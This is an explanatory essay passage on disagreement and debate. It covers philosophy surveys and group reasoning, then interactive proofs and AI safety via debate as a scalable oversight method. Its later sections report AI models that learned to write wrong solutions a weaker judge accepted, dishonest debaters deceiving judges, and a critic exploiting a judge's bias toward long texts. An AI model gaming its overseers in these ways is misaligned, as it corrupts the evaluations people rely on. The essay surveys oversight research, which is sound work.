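Leading supporters of each theory continued to accept it, though not necessarily out of stubbornness, because such theories don't predict brain scan results on their own. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a different adversarial collaboration, explains that a theory may need additional assumptions before it predicts anything about a given experiment, and that its supporters may then have little confidence in the prediction. The search for an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction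 can also lead researchers to test something peripheral to the theories. When a prediction fails, either the theory or one of the added assumptions is false, and supporters have to choose which to give up, as Charmides did when Socrates showed him that three of his beliefs conflicted.

The test was still worth doing. Both sides had to say what they expected before they saw the data, and they now share a set of results that any later version of either theory has to explain. Scholars who have joined adversarial collaborations describe similar gains. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in this last group had learned when their own prediction holds and when their opponent's does.

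### Why philosophers still disagree

Philosophers have been arguing for more than two thousand years, and many of them are trained in logic. If skilled argument were enough to produce agreement, they should agree on many questions by now.

David Bourget and David Chalmers used the PhilPapers surveys to measure how close philosophers have come to agreement. In the 2020 survey, which about 1,800 philosophers answered, 52% accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is physical, and 32% rejected it or leaned against it. The split was 62% to 26% in favour of objective moral truths. On free will, 59% thought it could exist in a world where earlier events determine everything. Another 19% thought that we have free will but that it could not exist in such a world, and 11% thought we have none. Some questions came closer to consensus. For example, about 80% accepted that there is an external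 world and that we can know about it.

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers concludes from the earlier, 2009 survey that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions the way mathematicians and natural scientists have. He accepts that they have made progress by drawing useful distinctions and showing that some views are untenable. In 1963, for instance, Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples to the idea that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers accepted them. Such a counterexample is highly demonstrable, because a reader needs only to imagine the case and agree that the person in it lacks knowledge.

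Chalmers thinks arguments for positive answers rarely work as well because an opponent can nearly always reject a premise without giving up too much. This leads to what he calls "sophisticated disagreement", in which both sides know exactly which premise they disagree about. Someone who rejects a premise in Euclid's proof about primes would have to give up ordinary arithmetic, which is a much greater loss.

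Philosophy is also subject to a selection effect. When people found reliable ways to answer questions about motion or the chemical elements, those questions moved out of philosophy into sciences of their own, leaving philosophers with the ones that nobody knows how to settle. Mathematicians benefit from the opposite selection, since they can set aside whatever they can't state precisely enough to prove. The surveys therefore show that philosophical questions are hard to settle, but not that philosophers argue badly.

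We can't easily break the tie by asking specialists. About 70% of philosophers of religion believe in God, compared with fewer than 20% of philosophers overall. The specialists may know better arguments, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject.

### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a theory that explains why groups do much better than individuals on the selection task. They hold that human reasoning evolved to persuade others and to judge whether to believe their arguments. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they called the way people produce reasons "biased and lazy" and the way they evaluate other people's reasons much more objective and demanding. Someone thinking alone therefore mostly produces reasons for a first guess, while in a group the other members find the weak points in those reasons.

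*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, describes experiments in which the surprising answer to a puzzle spread through large groups when people could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers.

But discussion can make people's views more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two towns in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups of people from the same town. Afterwards the liberals were on average more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private written answers, and members of the same group differed less than before.

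Mercier can explain this too. In a 2016 review, he argued that the more people's opinions conflict, the more time they spend evaluating arguments rather than producing them, and the better the outcome. In a like-minded group nobody has a reason to object, so the members collect more arguments for what they already think. The theory can still be proved wrong, because it predicts that discussion should help less when everybody shares the same bias.

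Massolo and colleagues found something like that with invalid arguments that had believable conclusions. Groups judged about 50% of them correctly, compared with 61% for individuals. One of the arguments was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could still be true if every writer were a famous woman who doesn't act. Everyone believed the conclusion, so presumably nobody looked for a counterexample.

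But disagreement isn't always necessary. Three of the Swiss groups solved the puzzle about Linda even though all their members had started with the same wrong answer. People don't need a common goal either. In Maciejovsky and Budescu's *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (2007), participants who competed in auctions based on the selection task learned as much as people in ordinary discussion groups.

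Disagreement isn't sufficient either. The forecasters held opposite views, worked hard and understood each other, which is close to what Mercier and Sperber recommend, yet they barely changed their minds. Mercier and Sperber could reply that neither side had an argument as good as the one about Linda. That is probably true, but then the success of a discussion depends at least as much on the question as on how people argue. A listener can check the two-sentence explanation of the Linda puzzle, but the case for or against an AI catastrophe takes many steps, and no participant could check them all. Formal debate before a judge is meant to overcome this difficulty by having opponents point to the step that matters.

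## Debate before a judge: from interactive proofs to AI debate

Suppose Alice says that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,307. Bob has added up the same list and says she is wrong. A judge has to decide between them but has time for only a few sums. The true total is 51,300, and the judge can use the following method to find out that Alice is wrong.

1. Alice states the totals of the first 512 numbers and the last 512. She says 25,800 and 25,507. These have to add up to 51,307, or the judge will see at once that something is wrong.
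2. Bob picks a half whose total is wrong. The true totals are 25,800 and 25,500, so he picks the second half.
3. Alice splits that half into two lists of 256 numbers and states their totals, which have to add up to 25,507. Bob picks again.
4. After ten rounds a single number is left. Alice has to claim, say, that the 613th number is 54. The judge looks it up, finds 47, and rules against her.

If Alice's current claim is false, at least one of her next two claims must also be false, because two correct totals never add up to an incorrect one. Bob can then pick the false claim. If her original total were correct, she could state the true totals in every round, and Bob would lose whatever he picked. The judge therefore reaches the right verdict by checking ten additions and one number on the list. For a trillion numbers, forty rounds would be enough.

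Bob has to be competent, though. If Alice's whole error is in one number and Bob picks halves at random, his chance of reaching that number is 1 in 1,024.

### Random questions instead of an opponent

A judge can sometimes manage without a second debater. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined an interactive proof as a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power but may lie. The verifier has limited time but can ask random questions. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

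The judge asks about a mixture of the two halves, because asking about a random half would fail for the same reason that a careless Bob does. After Alice has stated both totals, the judge picks a random number *r* and asks about a new list of 512 numbers. Each is (1 − *r*) times a number from the first half plus *r* times its counterpart in the second half. Alice's two totals already commit her to a total for this list. If *r* is 5, that total is −4 × 25,800 + 5 × 25,507 = 24,335. The true total is 24,300, so Alice now has to defend a false total for a list half as long.

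At most one value of *r* makes the error disappear. If the judge picks *r* at random from a million values, Alice's error has at most a one in a million chance of disappearing in each round, and at most a one in 100,000 chance over all ten rounds.

At the end, the judge has to check one number, which is a mixture of all 1,024 originals. If the list is arbitrary, the judge has to read all of it to calculate the mixture. But if a suitable formula generates the numbers, the judge can calculate the mixture directly by putting the ten random values into the formula.

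Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed a general form of this technique, and in 1990 Adi Shamir built on it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that interactive proofs can settle when the verifier's time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limit on the number of moves.

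A verifier who can only read a written proof can settle only the problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. PSPACE contains all of these problems and, as far as anyone can tell, many more. Asking the prover random questions therefore seems to let a verifier settle far more problems.

### Debate in place of a written proof

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed using an opponent instead of random questions. They wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. Developers train these systems partly by having people rate their answers, which works only if the raters can recognise a good answer. In the proposal, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and the winner gets a reward.

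To see what an opponent adds, let *H* be the quick procedure by which the judge reaches a verdict on a question *q*. If Alice simply submits a proof *x*, she can establish a "yes" whenever

there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts.

These are the problems in NP. If Bob may answer with a statement *y*, Alice wins only when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts.

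Each further pair of statements adds another "there is" and another "for every". Computer scientists already knew that such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE if the number of statements can grow with the length of the question. So a judge with limited time can decide any of these problems by watching a perfectly played debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below some large number. Alice states the total and a count for each half of the range, Bob picks the half whose count is wrong, and they repeat this on smaller ranges until the judge only has to test whether one number is prime. For a limit of 300 digits this takes about a thousand rounds. They also compare debate to the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two equally strong professionals play on from it and count the score at the end.

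They hoped that debates about everyday questions could work similarly. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob replies that Bali is better. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport would arrive in time, and can ignore the many other facts about Alaska and Bali.

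### What the theorem assumes

The list of 1,024 numbers meets most of the theorem's assumptions so easily that they are hard to notice:

- Every dispute ends, within the allowed number of rounds, in a statement that the judge can check, and the judge checks it correctly.
- If a claim is false, an opponent can always find a reply that leads towards a false statement of this kind.
- The debaters and the judge understand each statement in the same way, and the debaters can't change what they have said.
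- Both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. Nobody could actually count the primes below a 300-digit number.
- One debater wins exactly when the other loses, so they have no reason to hide each other's lies.

Using debate to train an AI system also assumes that training brings the system close enough to perfect play. Irving and colleagues state that the theorem is only an analogy for debates with human judges. They base the practical proposal on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where this is true.

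### When the last step is not arithmetic

Human judges may get even a simple final step wrong. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. A debate follows one line of argument, which may end at a premise that both debaters know is true but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as taking a majority vote of several judges or finding out which people judge best.

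A judge doesn't always need to understand the subject. In another of their examples, two debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference. The judge may be able to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the technical terms mean, much as Lean's kernel does. But people often reason with concepts that nobody can reduce to rules, and then the judge has no such inference to check.

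Steps that are only probable cause a different problem. Suppose Alice claims that a typical series of 100 coin tosses consists entirely of heads. Bob can challenge any single toss, but heads is a plausible result for each of them. The mistake is in the series as a whole, so narrowing the dispute to one toss hides it. Here Bob could point to the number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always such a simple sign of the mistake.

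Vague terms were a serious obstacle in practice. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people debate short physics puzzles, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing.) One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The answers were hard to demonstrate to someone who had never studied the physics, and free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them.

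The team noticed that dishonest debaters could avoid giving precise answers. When new rules forced both sides to concentrate on one claim, the dishonest side could still reinterpret its words. The team therefore let debaters cross-examine several copies of their opponent who could not talk to each other. In games between people, team-mates played the copies. If an argument relies on a shifting meaning, the copies are likely to contradict each other. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped, but they were still improving the rules and did not publish a success rate. They were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, and chose puzzles that needed little of it because they wanted to study less exact reasoning.

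### Flaws that neither side can find

Even with exact terms and a perfect judge, a debate can fail if Alice gives a long argument for a false conclusion and neither side knows where the flaw is. Bob may be sure there is one because he knows the conclusion is false, but the rules require him to choose a step to attack, and he loses if he chooses a sound one. He would be in the same position in the opening example if he knew the total was wrong but had no time to add up the halves.

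One earlier response was to make the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols of this kind in which the honest side can win with limited computing power. This approach gives up the main advantage of the halving game, which is that nobody has to write out the whole argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the halving idea but changes what Bob does. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If neither of them can locate it, he can give Alice's claims probabilities that reflect his doubt,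 and she cannot reliably show that any particular one is wrong.

They compare this to reviewing computer code. A reviewer often can't find a bug but can guess where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If the programmer provides enough tests, the code is probably sound even if no single test is convincing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. The second is that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. Both guarantees apply to problems that can be broken down repeatedly into smaller ones, and both assume that the human judge's answers are correct.

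A suitable argument also has to be "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be true is not stable if the estimates can be off by 1%. Suppose all 100 steps are true but Bob gives each a 99% chance. His estimates still allow the conclusion to be false, since each step might fail in a different 1% of cases, and Alice can show only that any one estimate is slightly too low. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument. Instability does not lead it to accept false ones, because the estimator's guarantee does not depend on stability. But many mathematical arguments are long and need every step, so this is a significant limitation.

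The paper's main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because of a flawed definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected the definition, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired theorem.

### Experiments with a hidden story

Irving and colleagues ran the first small test with an image classifier as the judge, which saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

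*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates between people. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's student debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story but could ask questions and see short passages the debaters quoted. For comparison, some judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

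Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, though they saw only 3.5% of the story in an average debate. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, often because the judge could not get them to reveal the important passage, which an opponent in a debate can quote. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to make good use of the evidence, so more skilled debaters might have done better. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did no better with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%).

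*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested AI debaters on the same kind of stories, using later models, and found that debate clearly helped judges. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The study also made debaters and consultants more persuasive by selecting the arguments that another model found most convincing. AI judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This fits the claim that lies are harder to defend when somebody else can answer them.

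The design of the experiments favors debate, however, because the judges could not read the story, and two debaters with opposite aims are likely to quote the passages that matter. The experiments therefore show that debate can bring out hidden evidence. They are less informative about whether debate helps a judge who already has all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning, which is closer to the situation in the theory.

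### Judges who can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two situations. Weaker AI models judged stronger ones on nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics, science and logic. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when no text was hidden from the judges, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering the questions themselves. Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat, since the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

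*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps. One AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another said whether it agreed, and both then argued their case. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the answer, judged whether the answer was right. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only the first model. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two.

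In the three successful combinations, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through the program on that input. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

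They also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. The theory relies on long exchanges that narrow a dispute down to one small step, so these results support the value of criticism in general more than they support the theory.

Some judges may do better with a less combative format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers tried to resolve their disagreements step by step instead of arguing to win. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judge's results were 6.3% better than with debate, but two stronger judges' results were 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

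### Judges who already have an opinion

The readers of the science fiction stories had no opinion about the answers beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had opinions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They arranged for about half of each group to start with a false belief about the topic. Nobody had a hidden text to quote from. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of an AI model, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

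The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. With only two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above guessing, and the debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group. The groups ended nine points apart, which could easily be due to chance with about a hundred people in each.

Combining the verdicts of several judges helped, as Irving and colleagues had suggested. Groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% if they had voted beforehand. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

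Results for AI judges in the same project were mixed. When no beliefs were planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit for people may not carry over to weaker AI judges. This matters because developers would like to use AI judges to save human time.

Human judges can be misled too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing one debater's rhetorical style moved the verdicts of 369 judges towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whichever side was right. The study kept only debates in which the change had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such changes is probably smaller.

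### Training with debate

All these experiments tested debates between people or already trained AI models. The original proposal was to train models by rewarding them for winning debates, which could make them better at finding mistakes or better at fooling the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used competition-style mathematics problems so they could check the model's answers against known ones, but they kept the known answers out of the training.

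In the ordinary version, a model solved problems and a weaker model decided whether to reward it. The first model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who won when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it according to the known answers. The gain from adding a critic is small, but the model also kept its accuracy. This matters for questions without known answers, where nobody can tell when to stop training.

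The critic needed a word limit because the judge was biased towards long texts. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that training by debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so lying was evidently no harder there than refuting a lie.

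### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, has also suggested how people might use this kind of argument among themselves. His essay *Argument, intuition, and recursion* is about questions that neither proof nor experiment can settle, such as how soon AI will reach a certain level or what a new policy will do.

Christiano starts with an economist who uses simple textbook models to work out the effects of tariffs. After enough calculations, the economist can guess what a model will predict without working it out. The economist can then consider more complicated arguments, answering the smaller questions in them by intuition. Working through those arguments improves the intuition further. According to the empirical account, mathematicians train their intuition on calculations in much the same way. The economist would do better to learn from thousands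 of real tariffs, but for many questions there are too few real cases.

When Alice and Bob disagree about such a question, they usually also disagree about too many smaller ones to discuss them all. Christiano suggests that they argue before a third person, Judy, who wants to know the answer.

1. Alice explains her view in terms of answers to simpler questions.
2. Alice and Bob discuss the answers on which they differ. They make sure that they mean the same thing and take each other's opinion into account.
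3. They pick the most important disagreement that remains and treat it in the same way.
4. When they have no significant disagreement left, or the question is simple enough, Judy decides.
5. At least one of them has now turned out to be wrong about what Judy would conclude. That person adjusts their intuitions, and they start again from the top.

Alice and Bob learn from each round of this procedure how far to trust their own intuitions and each other's, and they can apply this to questions they never discuss. Unlike the halving game, the procedure does not settle the original question in one pass.

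Christiano argues that Alice and Bob cannot go on disagreeing strongly forever if they learn from their mistakes. Suppose Alice expects Judy to end up 80% confident in a claim, Bob expects 20%, and Judy ends up at 60%. Alice was off by 20 points and Bob by 40, but the midpoint between them, 50%, was off by only 10. The midpoint is always closer than at least one of their predictions, though not always both. A person whose predictions are repeatedly worse than the midpoint has a good reason to move towards the other's view. Unlike Aumann's theorem, this argument does not require Alice and Bob to start from the same probabilities, because they can test their predictions against Judy's conclusions.

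Christiano admits he has little empirical evidence that the method works. He also says it will not help much if Bob does not believe the facts Alice reports, or if tiny disagreements about details grow into large ones about the conclusion. The stability requirement in prover–estimator debate is meant to rule out a problem like the second.

His most important reservation is that Alice and Bob are predicting what Judy will believe, so at best the procedure draws out "the logical consequences of Judy's beliefs and standards of evidence". In the forecasters' disagreement about an AI catastrophe, a Judy who distrusts long theoretical arguments would probably side with the sceptics, while one who trusts them might side with the worried group, and both could reach these opposite conclusions while following the procedure perfectly.

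The judge in the opening example has the same power over the verdict, but it does no harm there because looking up the 613th number reliably shows what it is. For other questions, the mathematical theory does not remove Christiano's limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. The theorems in these analyses therefore guarantee, at most, the answer that the judge's judgments lead to. If those judgments are mistaken, a perfectly played debate will reproduce the mistake.
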